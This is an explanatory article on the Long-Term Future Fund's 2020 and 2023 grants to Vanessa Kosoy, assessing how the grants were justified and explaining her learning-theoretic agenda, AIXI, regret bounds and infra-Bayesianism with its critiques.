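# The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to Vanessa Kosoy for the learning-theoretic agenda

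## The fund, the researcher and the problem she set out to solve

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made grants from donors' money to reduce catastrophic risks, mostly from artificial intelligence. In November 2020 it gave the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and their alignment, which means making them pursue the goals people intend. It gave her another $100,000 in 2023 for the same research, which she calls the learning-theoretic agenda (LTA).

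### How the fund made grants

EA Funds, a donation platform of the effective altruism movement, ran the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) from 2017 until the fund closed in August 2026. Much of the money went to single researchers and small projects. The managers thought they had an advantage there because, according to the fund's *September 2020* (2020), individual donors could not easily make grants to researchers and large foundations did less at that scale.

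Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal chose the grants in 2020 as volunteers. They answered questions from the public that December in *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020). The fund's next chair later recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund held three rounds a year at the time, each with about 50 applications and about $450,000 in grants.

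Anyone could apply. One fund manager took charge of each application and could interview the applicant, look at earlier work, or consult referees and outside experts before writing a short assessment. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* explains that the lead manager gives a score from −5 to +5, other managers may add theirs, and the fund makes the grant if the average exceeds a threshold. That threshold was between 2.0 and 2.5 for much of the fund's history and later rose to 2.9. Since the other scores were optional, one enthusiastic manager could in principle get an application funded. Practice varied, and in the round described in *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), the managers combined independent votes with discussion, then passed their recommendations to the Centre for Effective Altruism for legal and financial checks.

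After each round, the fund published a payout report with grantees' names, amounts and, for many grants, reasons signed by a manager. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), which covers Kosoy's first grant, mentions that grantees saw their write-ups before publication. This helps prevent factual errors, and probably also makes the write-ups kinder than the private discussion.

In the *Long-Term Future Fund* session, the managers described their review process as light, good enough for small grants but not for holding large organisations to account. Gleave said the fund would back projects that were likely to fail if the possible gain was large, but set a higher bar for renewals because it did not want to pay twice for something that was clearly not working.

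### Kosoy's work before the first grant

Kosoy worked in technology start-ups before 2020. The Org's *Vanessa Kosoy*, a third-party professional profile, lists two companies she co-founded, Epicycle Technologies and Metaqube, and senior jobs at others. It also lists a post as research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, and describes her research there as the mathematical formalisation of general intelligence and value alignment.

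Kosoy was associated with MIRI by September 2016, when a draft of her first long paper carried a MIRI email address. On the last day of that year, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) introduced her as a research associate. MIRI was still supporting her in December 2023, when Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* presented her as an independent researcher backed by MIRI and the LTFF. The fund therefore did not start her research career and was not her only source of money.

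*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) is about reasoning with too little computing power. Some questions have a definite answer that nobody can work out in the time available, such as whether a given 500-digit number has an even number of prime factors. Kosoy proposed that a reasoner with limited resources should treat such an answer as a random variable, even though it isn't random, and asked which estimate is the best a fast algorithm can give. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* credits the paper to her and Alexander Appel, later her co-author on other work. The list also includes a 2017 paper of hers on forecasting with incomplete models, which describe only some features of the world. For example, a forecaster might know that every second digit of a sequence is zero but know nothing about the others.

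Both papers concern an agent that is smaller than the world it has to deal with. This theme runs through the learning-theoretic agenda, which Kosoy first set out in 2018, more than two years before the fund first paid her.

### Why alignment would need a theory of agents

Kosoy's 2018 argument started from the possibility that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning very capable AI. If the first such system is misaligned and cannot be stopped, there will be no chance to correct the mistake, and evidence from weaker systems helps only if someone knows how far it carries over. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) argues again that without an underlying theory, it is hard to be confident that results extend to new scales, architectures and algorithms. Kosoy wants theory to supplement experiment, and expects the two together to extrapolate much better than experiment alone.

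She takes cryptography as her model for what theory can deliver. A cryptographer proves a protocol secure under stated assumptions, but users can still make it insecure by choosing a birthday as the password. Similarly, a proof that some AI design is aligned would hold inside a mathematical model, and people would then have to check that the model's assumptions are true of the real machine. All the doubt would be about a list of assumptions that anyone can inspect, whereas an informal argument may hide a mistake at any step. She expects a smaller benefit even if nobody ever completes such a proof, just as the concepts of heat, work and entropy help engineers reason about engines even when they calculate nothing.

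The agenda assumes that intelligence has a mathematical theory. Kosoy acknowledged in 2018 that nobody expects one for Rococo architecture. She conjectured that intelligence is different because it is a natural concept, the ability to pursue goals effectively in an environment one does not fully know.

The agenda focuses on agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to make and carry out plans. Kosoy expects both the catastrophes she fears and the protection against them to come from such systems. She argues that if nobody understands some aspect of agency, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity, and one that has it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and an unexplained mechanism is likely to make the designers miss. She therefore treats every poorly understood aspect of agency as relevant, which would justify work on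 very abstract questions. The argument depends heavily on both of these probability judgments. Someone who thinks that useful AI can fall well short of full agency, or that testing can make a mechanism safe before anyone can explain it, has no reason to accept it.

Readers of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* have divided along similar lines. One reviewer thought the approach was underrated because plans to automate alignment research with AI systems still need someone to work out which problems those systems should solve. Another liked the agenda but rated safety work based on idealised agents below plans that rely on automated research.

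### AIXI, the idealised agent

The LTA starts from AIXI, a definition of a perfectly rational learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It first gives each program a weight that halves with each additional bit of length, so a 100-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 110-bit one. This weighting, the Solomonoff prior, is a precise form of Occam's razor. As observations arrive, AIXI updates the weights by the rules of probability, and at every step it takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the current weights.

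Kosoy starts from AIXI because the few lines that define it cover learning, a preference for simple explanations, and planning. Most of her foundational problems are cases where AIXI fails or where nobody understands agents like it.

No computer can run AIXI, even in principle. Capping the running time of the programs it considers makes the agent computable but still hopelessly slow. Fast algorithms do exist for much poorer sets of environments, such as Markov decision processes with few states, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. These sets are too crude to describe the real world and usually have no counterpart to Occam's razor, and the algorithms work only if every mistake is reversible. If some mistakes are irreversible, even approximating the best plan is NP-hard, and a handful of simple candidate worlds is enough to make it so. This means that a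 fast general method for it would also solve a huge family of problems for which no fast method is known.

**Guarantees for the actual environment.** AIXI does well on average over all the worlds it considers, weighted by its prior. But an agent that does well on average can still fail in the actual world. For example, if its prior gives serious weight to the possibility that raising its left arm leads to disaster, it will never raise the arm, and so will never discover that this is false. Kosoy called this "Bayesian paranoia" in 2018. She wants a guarantee that an agent will do well in every environment in some broad class.

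The *hypothesis class* is the set of possible descriptions of the world that a learning agent considers. *Regret* is the reward that the agent loses over a period compared with a stated benchmark, here the best policy for the true environment. If the best policy for environment μ would earn V*(μ) in expectation over T steps, and the agent's policy π earns V(π, μ), then

regret = V*(μ) − V(π, μ).

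An agent learns a class if, in every environment in the class, its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. A theorem that limits regret in this way is called a regret bound. Such bounds matter for alignment because, if the reward represents what people want, an agent with low regret serves them nearly as well as it could have with full knowledge of its environment. Specifying that reward is a separate and difficult problem, because nobody can write human values down as a reward function, so the agent has to learn them too.

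Irreversible mistakes, or traps, rule out such a bound for AIXI's class. Kosoy's example needs only two worlds. In world 1, action A leads to a reward of 0 per step forever, and action B to a reward of 1. In world 2 the rewards are swapped. The agent chooses once and then collects rewards for 1,000 steps. An agent that knew which world it was in would collect 1,000. One that picks A with probability *p* has an expected regret of 1,000*p* in world 1 and 1,000(1 − *p*) in world 2. These add up to 1,000 whatever *p* is, so at least one of them is 500 or more. The agent learns which world it is in immediately after choosing, but by then it can't switch. If it could switch after the first step, it would lose at most 1. However long the period, the expected regret in one of the two worlds is at least half of the attainable reward, so no learner has low regret in both.

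AIXI's hypothesis class contains both of these worlds and countless others like them. No agent could have met this standard of success, so the fault lies in the standard, and the open question is what to demand instead. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that people do avoid traps, because they model the world well enough to foresee dangers and test the model with low-stakes experiments first. This works only where there are safe clues before the fatal choice, as the commenter granted, and the two-world example has none. A theory would have to state which kinds of world have such clues, and Kosoy had been looking for an assumption of this sort since 2018. By then she had also developed delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent sometimes hands control to a human adviser and learns from the adviser which actions are safe. She conceded that this moves the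 difficulty elsewhere, because humanity as a whole has had no adviser.

Even without traps, an environment with a short description can take a very long time to learn. A terminal with a 20-bit password, where a wrong entry only means starting again, can be described by a few fixed rules plus the 20 bits. But there are about a million possible passwords, so a learner needs about half a million attempts on average, and each additional bit doubles that number.

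Learning theorists call a problem nonrealizable when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Real agents normally face this problem because they can compute only with hypotheses simpler than themselves, while the world that contains them is more complex. Other agents add to the difficulty. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, the computation never ends.

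A toy example shows how badly ordinary Bayesian learning can go wrong here. An agent believes that a coin lands heads either three times in four or one time in four, and starts with equal confidence in each. The coin actually follows a simple pattern, alternating between heads and tails. After the first heads, the agent puts 75% on the heads-heavy coin and bets on heads again, but tails comes up. The two results cancel, its beliefs return to 50–50, and the cycle repeats. Half of its bets are blind guesses and the other half are always wrong, so it does worse than someone who guesses at random.

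Mathematicians have a rich theory of how to handle nonrealizable settings in prediction and classification, but Kosoy found far less on how to handle them when an agent's actions change what happens next. She and Appel built infra-Bayesianism mainly to fill this gap. In their theory, one hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions.

AIXI's reward depends only on what it observes, but people care about things they never see, such as how many others suffer from malaria. The obvious fix is to score each observation by the expected number of cases given that observation. But if a report fits two situations equally well, one with no cases and one with 200,000, the agent scores it as 100,000, which is wrong in both. A guarantee about such averages does not carry over to the actual situation. Two agents with different sensors also cannot share a goal if each has goals only about its own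 inputs.

AIXI judges a hypothesis by how short a program can describe the agent's own stream of inputs and outputs. The agent therefore treats its own point of view as part of the basic structure of the universe, a fault Kosoy calls Cartesian privilege. Physicists instead judge a theory by its equations for particles and fields, which would become far more complicated if rewritten as a rule for the colours falling on one person's retina. In 2018 Kosoy had complained of a related flaw, that AIXI assumes nothing outside can alter its reasoning, although an intruder can break into a robot's computer and change the software. An agent cannot learn about that danger from experience, because the first such change may make it a different agent.

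The 2023 list adds the problem of working out the goals behind imperfect behaviour. A machine must do this to learn human values by watching people, but any behaviour is perfectly rational for someone whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way. Kosoy thinks a suitable measure of simplicity can exclude such empty explanations, though others have argued that behaviour alone can never show what a person's goals are.

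She also thought theorists should first ask what an agent could learn with unlimited computing power, then what it could learn with a rough limit on computation, and only then what a practical machine could do. The algorithms developed along the way mostly serve to prove that a guarantee is possible, and she was ready to discard them.

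## The two grants and the reasons given for them

Oliver Habryka evaluated both of Kosoy's grants. He wrote that he did not fully understand the work, so his reasons for the grants are mostly reasons to trust other people who did.

### The 2020 grant

The Long-Term Future Fund dated the payout 29 November 2020. Kosoy's $100,000 grant was the largest of ten in a regular round of about $355,000, and made up 28% of the total. The next largest, for a study of long-range forecasting, was for up to $55,000. Outside the regular round, the fund promised up to $150,000 to Richard Ngo for a three-year doctorate at Cambridge. The fund stated no period for Kosoy's grant, so its annual rate and the date the money ran out are unknown.

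Habryka first noted that Kosoy had been active in the field for years and had written dozens of posts and hundreds of comments for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss alignment work. He said he had not had the opportunity to understand her agenda fully and had relied primarily on references from researchers at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at Oxford, and from a few independent researchers. He called the references strongly positive. He said that not all of the referees thought the agenda was the most promising direction in the field, but almost all thought it was worth pursuing and that Kosoy should have the money to do so.

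He also had some first-hand evidence, having benefited from her work on quantilization and inverse reinforcement learning. A quantilizer picks at random among the best-scoring few per cent of ordinary actions instead of taking the single best-scoring action, which is more likely to exploit some error in the score. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of inferring goals from behaviour, which is one of the problems on her agenda.

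Habryka also cited her criticism of other people's work. He pointed to her comment on Andrew Critch's overview of research areas and their relevance to existential risk from AI, and praised her reviews for the 2018 LessWrong Review, in which members of an online forum reassessed that year's posts. Such criticism is useful evidence for a funder who can't follow the applicant's own proofs, because the funder can read the article under review and judge whether the criticism is right. But it is evidence of good judgment about other people's ideas, and a good critic's own research programme can still fail.

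This grant excited Habryka more than any other in the round. He thought technical work on AI risk was among the best uses of additional money, but he had rarely found researchers in the area who excited him, because most people struggled to make any progress on the problems. Kosoy's research seemed to him to address the core problems in alignment and to be a "trailhead" for further research.

The references do not quite support that conclusion. "Worth pursuing" is a modest verdict that a dozen research directions could earn at once. Scarcity strengthens the case for funding somewhat, because when very few people are making progress on a problem, a new approach may deserve money even if it will probably fail. But whether the agenda goes to the heart of alignment depends on its content, of which Habryka had only a partial view.

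The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) posted the same write-ups on the Effective Altruism Forum, where nobody challenged him in the comments. One commenter, evidently a grantee, thanked the fund and its donors and promised to justify their trust. Others approved of the fund's policies on anonymous grants and returned money, or praised its choice of projects.

### The 2023 grant

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the fund's grantmaking from January 2022 to April 2023. The fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million in that time, so Kosoy's second grant, of $100,000, was less than 1% of the total. It covered half of her stipend for two years, or $50,000 a year, and MIRI paid the other half. This implies a full stipend of $100,000 a year, although Habryka gave no figure for MIRI's contribution.

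Money was tighter than in 2020. The fund had raised its funding threshold at the end of 2022, and it estimated that the new threshold would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Kosoy's grant came after the change, so it presumably had to meet the higher standard.

The payout report's table gives April 2023 as the decision date. Such dates sometimes differ between sources. The same table gives April 2023 for a $220,000 grant to Alexander Turner, another alignment researcher, but the grant page *Alexander Turner* gives an award date of 1 January 2023, which looks like a default for an entry that originally had only a year. If Kosoy's stipend started in April 2023, it ran until about the spring of 2025.

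The two known grants to Kosoy date from 2020 and 2023. Some accounts date them to 2019–2021, which does not fit the fund's reports. Kosoy is not among the 23 recipients in the April 2019 *Long-Term Future Fund* report or the recipients listed in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021). In 2023 Habryka mentioned only one earlier grant to her, from the last quarter of 2020. This record may be incomplete, because his list of Turner's earlier grants in the same document omits one from April 2019. The fund also kept some grants private, and Bergal, Habryka and colleagues left two out of *December 2021* at the recipients' request. Kosoy's 2020 grant may well have paid for work done in 2021.

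Habryka was much more guarded the second time. He called his view of the quality of Kosoy's work "primarily indirect" because he had engaged relatively little with the central agenda. The work was technically dense, and he had not found anyone else who could explain it to him in a fairly straightforward way. He had heard that an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast, which the fund was also paying for, was an easier introduction. Habryka again had positive references, "a decent number" of them, and again took Kosoy's contributions to other people's discussions as a sign that she understood the alignment problem deeply. But he no longer said that her work excited him, and he did not rank the grant against any others.

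Habryka guessed at what the research might achieve, but warned that he was deferring to other people so heavily that he did not particularly trust his own predictions. He expected Kosoy's inquiries to reveal important confusions and mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence will work. He thought resolving these would make researchers better at choosing among the many possible approaches to alignment. He called this "Deconfusion Research", a term for work meant to clarify basic concepts rather than build a system.

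This is a more modest aim than creating a mathematical theory of alignment, which is how the fund described the project in 2020. It is also more plausible, because the theory could do some good without ever being finished. But deconfusion works only if other researchers absorb the ideas, and Habryka had just said that he could find nobody to explain them to him. A few specialists might eventually pass on the main lessons in simpler terms. The benefit Habryka expected depends on this, but he did not discuss how it would happen.

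The only results he mentioned were "various public blog posts", which he linked to. He did not single out any theorem or idea in them, or say which posts Kosoy had written with the fund's money.

### The case for trusting referees, and its limits

As a part-time fund manager with many applications to review, Habryka could not spend months learning a new branch of mathematics to assess one of them. Researchers who had already read Kosoy's work were better placed to judge it. If he had refused to support anything he could not follow himself, he would have favoured research that is easy to explain, and the fund would have missed difficult foundational work that few other donors were likely to fund. Some of the referees preferred other approaches to alignment, which strengthens his case. Researchers with different priorities often compete for the same money, so a recommendation from one of them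 is stronger evidence than one from an enthusiast.

The fund treated other applicants the same way. One of the main reasons EA Funds (2019) gave for an earlier grant was that top researchers had responded well to the recipient's posts on the Alignment Forum. He also had strong testimonials from alignment researchers. In April 2019 Alex Zhu, then a fund manager, recommended three people for deconfusion research and left it to researchers at MIRI to assess the quality of their work. But he had talked with all three about their ideas and found their directions promising.

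Donors could not weigh the references for Kosoy, because Habryka did not say who the referees were, how many there were, or what doubts they had. The fund disclosed more about the outside review of another grant in the 2020 round, which was less than half the size of Kosoy's. This grant gave up to $40,000 to a doctoral student who wished to remain anonymous. Because the anonymity made the fund less accountable to donors, the managers asked Rohin Shah, a well-known AI safety researcher unaffiliated with the fund, to review the decision. Adam Gleave published Shah's opinion that the grant was clearly good enough, along with Shah's main concern, that the student might not work on safety after graduating.

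The fund could have published the most serious objection to Kosoy's agenda without naming the referees. There are good reasons to keep their names confidential, especially in a small field where they will keep meeting the people they have judged.

Some of the referees in 2020 came from MIRI, where Kosoy was a research associate. Habryka disclosed where the references came from but did not mention Kosoy's position there. Colleagues often know a researcher's work best, and there is no sign that any of them acted improperly. The bigger worry is shared assumptions, since most people who work on the theory of alignment have already decided that theory will help. They can judge whether Kosoy's mathematics is sound and addresses the problems she has chosen, but they are less able to judge whether anyone will need the answers. The references from FHI and from independent researchers reduce this problem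 but don't remove it. People in such a small field read each other's work and pick up each other's opinions, so five favourable references may represent fewer than five independent judgments.

The Long-Term Future Fund had a practice for handling conflicts of interest among its own managers. When it funded the alignment researcher Adam Shimi in 2021, it recorded that Evan Hubinger of MIRI, a guest manager who had been working with Shimi, took no part in the vote or the final discussion. Neither write-up of Kosoy's grants has a similar note about the referees.

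MIRI paid half of the stipend in 2023, which suggests that it valued the work, since paying someone for two years is a bigger commitment than writing a favourable reference. But MIRI stood to gain if another funder shared the cost, so any praise from its staff that year should count for slightly less. Habryka did not say where the 2023 references came from.

The fund also published no assessment of the first grant before making the second. It did publish one for theoretical work when it renewed its support for Joe Collman, an independent alignment researcher. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) includes Gleave's account of what Collman had done with two earlier grants. Collman had found a new problem with debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge reach the right answer. Gleave thought this was valuable but was uneasy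 about how little tangible output there was. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt and granted another $35,000, but wrote that he would put more weight on concrete output if Collman applied again. Kosoy's renewal was almost three times as large, and the fund gave donors no comparable account of it.

Workload probably explains part of the difference. The fund received about 35 applications a month in late 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023, and the managers had already warned that their write-ups would become shorter. Habryka may have examined the first grant's results in private, but donors had no way of knowing. Bergal acknowledged in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had "fairly little insight" into how the fund operated.

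### A researcher whose work Habryka had followed

Habryka's entry on Turner's grant, directly above Kosoy's in the 2023 report, shows how he reasoned when he knew the research better. Turner's grant was $220,000 for one year of full-time work, more than twice the yearly stipend implied by Kosoy's grant. Habryka explained how he had arrived at Turner's figure but not Kosoy's. The fund commonly aimed for about 70% of what a grantee could earn in industry in the same location and also considered how much the applicant had asked for, so either factor could explain the gap.

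Habryka had first recommended Turner in April 2019, for $30,000. Turner was then working on impact measures, which are ways of penalising an AI agent for changing its surroundings too much. Habryka thought they were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment. He was impressed that Turner had taught himself the mathematics from textbooks, started on open problems early, and asked for criticism in public. But he wrote that he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not such a large one, if other alignment researchers he trusted had not been excited about the work. He relied on referees for Turner then, much as he later did for Kosoy.

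By 2023 he could rely on his own reading. He still disagreed "pretty strongly" with Turner's choice of direction. He had been unenthusiastic about Turner's theorems on why AI agents might seek power, and was only a little more excited about shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent many small values that become active in different situations. But he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years, because Turner's work kept turning up more of interest than he had expected. He thought it more important to reward research that showed he had been partly wrong than research whose effects he could already predict. Among other complaints, he regretted the very academic presentation of the power-seeking theorems, because it had led people to overestimate what the theorems proved.

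The case for Turner is the more convincing of the two, even though Habryka liked the direction less. Anyone can read Turner's theorems and judge whether Habryka's praise and complaints are fair. Habryka could also notice for himself if Turner's work got worse, whereas he would have had to rely on someone else to tell him if Kosoy's did.

The same history also supports listening to referees. Habryka had underestimated a line of research he could follow reasonably well, and if he had trusted only his own judgment in 2019, Turner would probably have received less money or none. So Habryka had good reason to give other people's opinions of Kosoy a lot of weight in 2020. By 2023 he had seen enough of Turner's results to check the early endorsements himself, but he was still relying on references for Kosoy.

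## Infra-Bayesianism and the objections to it

Infra-Bayesianism is the best-known part of the learning-theoretic agenda. It is meant to let an agent do well in a world too complex for any of its hypotheses to fully describe.

Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Infra-Bayesianism*, dates their introduction to 26 August 2020 and the two main technical posts to the next day, three months before the fund paid out Kosoy's first grant. According to their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they had been working on it for five months by then. Kosoy supplied almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel wrote the text and filled in the proofs. The decision rule, the method of updating and the treatment of Newcomb's problem date from these posts, so the grant cannot have caused them. The next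 technical post appeared on 16 December 2020, only 17 days after the payout. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the largest extension of the theory, followed on 30 November 2021.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

The forecaster from the earlier example knows only that every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 0. No single probability distribution can express only that, because it must also assign a probability to every pattern of odd-numbered bits. Treating the odd bits as fair coin flips, for example, gives each pattern of three a probability of 1/8, which is a substantial claim and is false if the odd bits spell out a text. Averaging several distributions doesn't help, because the result is another single distribution.

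A credal set can express the regularity that every even-numbered bit is 0 without assuming anything about the odd bits. It contains every distribution in which the even bits are certain to be 0. In some of these the odd bits are all 1, in others they are random, and in others they follow a rule that no computer could work out. Across the set, the probability of a given pattern of three odd bits ranges from 0 to 1. The set is convex, meaning any mixture of two members is also a member. Only a 1 in an even position can refute the hypothesis, so the hypothesis can be true of a world far more complex than the agent.

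Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with nonrealizability. They wanted an agent that does well whenever its environment has a simple property it can exploit, even if the environment as a whole is not simple.

Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) motivates infra-Bayesianism partly by the fact that an agent cannot simulate anything more complex than itself. In response, Vinayak Pathak, who has published on learning theory, doubted that this problem is as general as its proponents suggest and asked when a learner needs to simulate its hypotheses. In his example, an unknown function labels each graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines) with either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other or the size of the largest group with no joins at all. Both are intractable to compute in general.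 But the learner can ask for the label of a graph in which all *n* points are joined to each other. The answer is *n* under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so the learner can identify the function with one question. Pathak concluded that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole hypothesis class, not on how hard each hypothesis is to compute.

The example shows that a learner can identify a hypothesis it cannot simulate but, as Pathak granted, it uses a different notion of learning. An agent rewarded for predicting the next label would know which function generated the labels but still be unable to compute the label for a large graph. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy requires that the agent can feasibly find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis, and she says only that this usually makes the hypotheses feasible to simulate.

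### Choosing by the worst case

An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for acting on it. Let *C* be the set of environments that a hypothesis allows, and let E[U | π, μ] be the expected utility of policy π in environment μ. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

min over μ in *C* of E[U | π, μ].

Kosoy and Appel imagine an opponent, Murphy, who picks the worst environment in the set. If the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least as high as it would be in the one Murphy picks.

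Suppose option A pays 1 with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and option B pays 1 with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The worst cases are 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent picks B. A Bayesian who averages evenly over each interval gets 0.65 for A and 0.55 for B, and picks A. If A's true probability is 0.45, B is the better choice. If it is 0.9, choosing B gives up between 0.3 and 0.4 in expected payoff.

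Many readers find such an agent too cautious. A commenter on the introduction imagined a gambler choosing between slot machines who also knows that a meteor might come through the ceiling. Suppose gambling is worth 0.5 without a meteor and 0 with one, while saying goodbye to loved ones is worth 0.1 either way. If the agent puts both possibilities into one set, the worst case is 0 for gambling and 0.1 for saying goodbye, so it says goodbye.

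Appel agreed, but pointed out that an agent can also assign ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses, each of which is a set. If it gives 95% to the hypothesis that the machines work normally and 5% to one in which anything may happen, gambling scores 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and goodbyes still score 0.1. A disaster that is equally bad whatever the agent does does not affect the comparison. This answers the example, but it makes the agent's caution depend on which doubts are expressed as probabilities and which as sets. The decision rule does not determine how to divide them.

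Worst-case reasoning is easiest to defend when the agent has a real opponent. In a zero-sum game, if two infra-Bayesian agents can randomise and their hypotheses include the game, they will settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing strategy alone. For other settings, Kosoy conjectures that the worst-case rule can be derived from a set of axioms. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she wrote that a proof would do much to settle whether it is the right rule.

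Pathak had expected credal sets to be used differently. He would calculate ordinary regret in each environment, average it under each distribution in the set, and choose the policy whose worst average is lowest. In the example above, an agent that allows every distribution over the two intervals would then prefer A, because choosing A loses at most 0.2 (when A's probability is 0.4 and B's is 0.6), while choosing B can lose 0.4. This method is less pessimistic, but it again measures the agent against the best policy for the true environment, a standard that no learner can approach when the odd-numbered bits may follow any rule. Infra-Bayesian regret instead compares the agent's guaranteed reward with the best reward that any policy could guarantee under the hypothesis.

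### Updating beliefs without abandoning the plan

A Bayesian who plans for every contingency and then updates on what happens will still want to follow the plan. For an agent that uses sets of distributions, the obvious way of updating breaks this consistency. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and says "heads" or "tails", but has no idea which of two environments it is in. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

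Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in the first environment and makes no difference in the second, which leaves two policies to compare.

| Policy | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent plans to say "tails" every time. Then the coin lands heads, which was equally likely in both environments, so an agent that simply updates each one finds that "heads" earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and "tails" earns the reverse. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to keep to its plan.

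The remedy is for the agent to remember what the plan would have earned had the coin landed tails, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the first environment and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second. The agent adds this to half of what it can earn now, since heads had a probability of one half. Saying "heads" then scores 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, while saying "tails" scores 0.5 and 0.75. These are the figures in the table, so the agent says "tails" as planned.

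The full theory therefore uses more complicated objects than credal sets. It replaces a probability distribution with an infradistribution, each member of which combines a measure (probabilities that need not add up to 1) with a constant for the utility at stake in branches that did not happen. This makes the agent's updated beliefs depend, unusually, on its goals and on what it would have done in those branches. Kosoy acknowledges that the update rule is equivalent to one that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described. She and Appel gave it a different mathematical form and combined it with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

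### Environments that predict the agent

In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers an agent two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Whatever the second box holds, taking both gives the agent $1,000 more than taking the second alone, but agents who take only the second box end up with more money. The problem is awkward for standard learning theory because the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as on its actions.

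Kosoy and Appel turn it into an ordinary set of environments, one for each possible prediction. They add a rule that if the agent ever acts against the environment's prediction, it enters "Nirvana" and receives infinite reward. Murphy wants to keep the agent out of Nirvana, and so always picks the environment with the correct prediction.

| Policy | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
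|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. If the reward in Nirvana is infinite, the trick works only for agents that do not randomise, though an agent can still consult a random number generator in its environment. In another version, Nirvana gives the maximum ordinary reward forever. This version is mathematically neater but covers fewer problems.

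The trick looks contrived, since it rules out wrong predictions by stipulation. Appel later wrote that it had started as a "weird hack" but followed naturally once the mathematics was in its most elegant form. Kosoy defends it by arguing that a standard reinforcement learner can fail to find the best policy in repeated games of this kind, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably succeeds in a large class of them.

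One variant of the problem falls outside that class. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent, on seeing it full, to take that box alone. Murphy can then use a false prediction to keep the large box empty, and the agent, never seeing it full, cannot prove the prediction wrong. A little noise fixes this, because if the box is sometimes full by accident, a false prediction risks sending the agent to Nirvana. Kosoy leans towards accepting failure in the noiseless case. She argues that an agent should discard a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, and that an agent that refuses to do so cannot learn.

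### Matolcsi's review

David Matolcsi, who trained in pure mathematics, spent three and a half months studying infra-Bayesianism in a fellowship programme where Kosoy was a mentor. He published a mostly critical review in February 2023, two months before the fund decided on her second grant.

He had expected the long technical posts to solve much of the problem they began with. He found many definitions and conjectures, but very few useful properties that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents and could not be proved for AIXI. The theory handled Newcomb's problem well and seemed to improve on classical learning theory when the true environment was not among the hypotheses, but he could not tell by how much. It did not address irreversible mistakes or AIXI's impossible demands on computing power. He suspected that an infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses would also have to be infeasibly detailed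 before it could act well. He thought the output was impressive for two people working for a few years, but he advised newcomers to try inventing their own framework before studying this one. The regret theorems that Kosoy and Appel published in 2024 and 2025 partly address his complaint about missing results.

Matolcsi also doubted that any theory of ideal agents would help in time. He gave the example of Napoleon, who had goals and changed his mind in response to evidence. Knowing whether Napoleon was closer to a Bayesian or an infra-Bayesian would not have helped his teachers or the British generals much. Matolcsi expected the first dangerous AI systems to be similarly messy. Kosoy hopes that theory will either guide the design of more comprehensible systems or reveal what existing systems approximate, but Matolcsi considered both unlikely.

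The difficulty of the material has made the objections harder to settle. In January 2021 Adam Shimi called the original posts "really dense" and wrote an explanation of them. Kosoy and Appel now advise beginners to start with Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* because their own introduction uses obsolete notation.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

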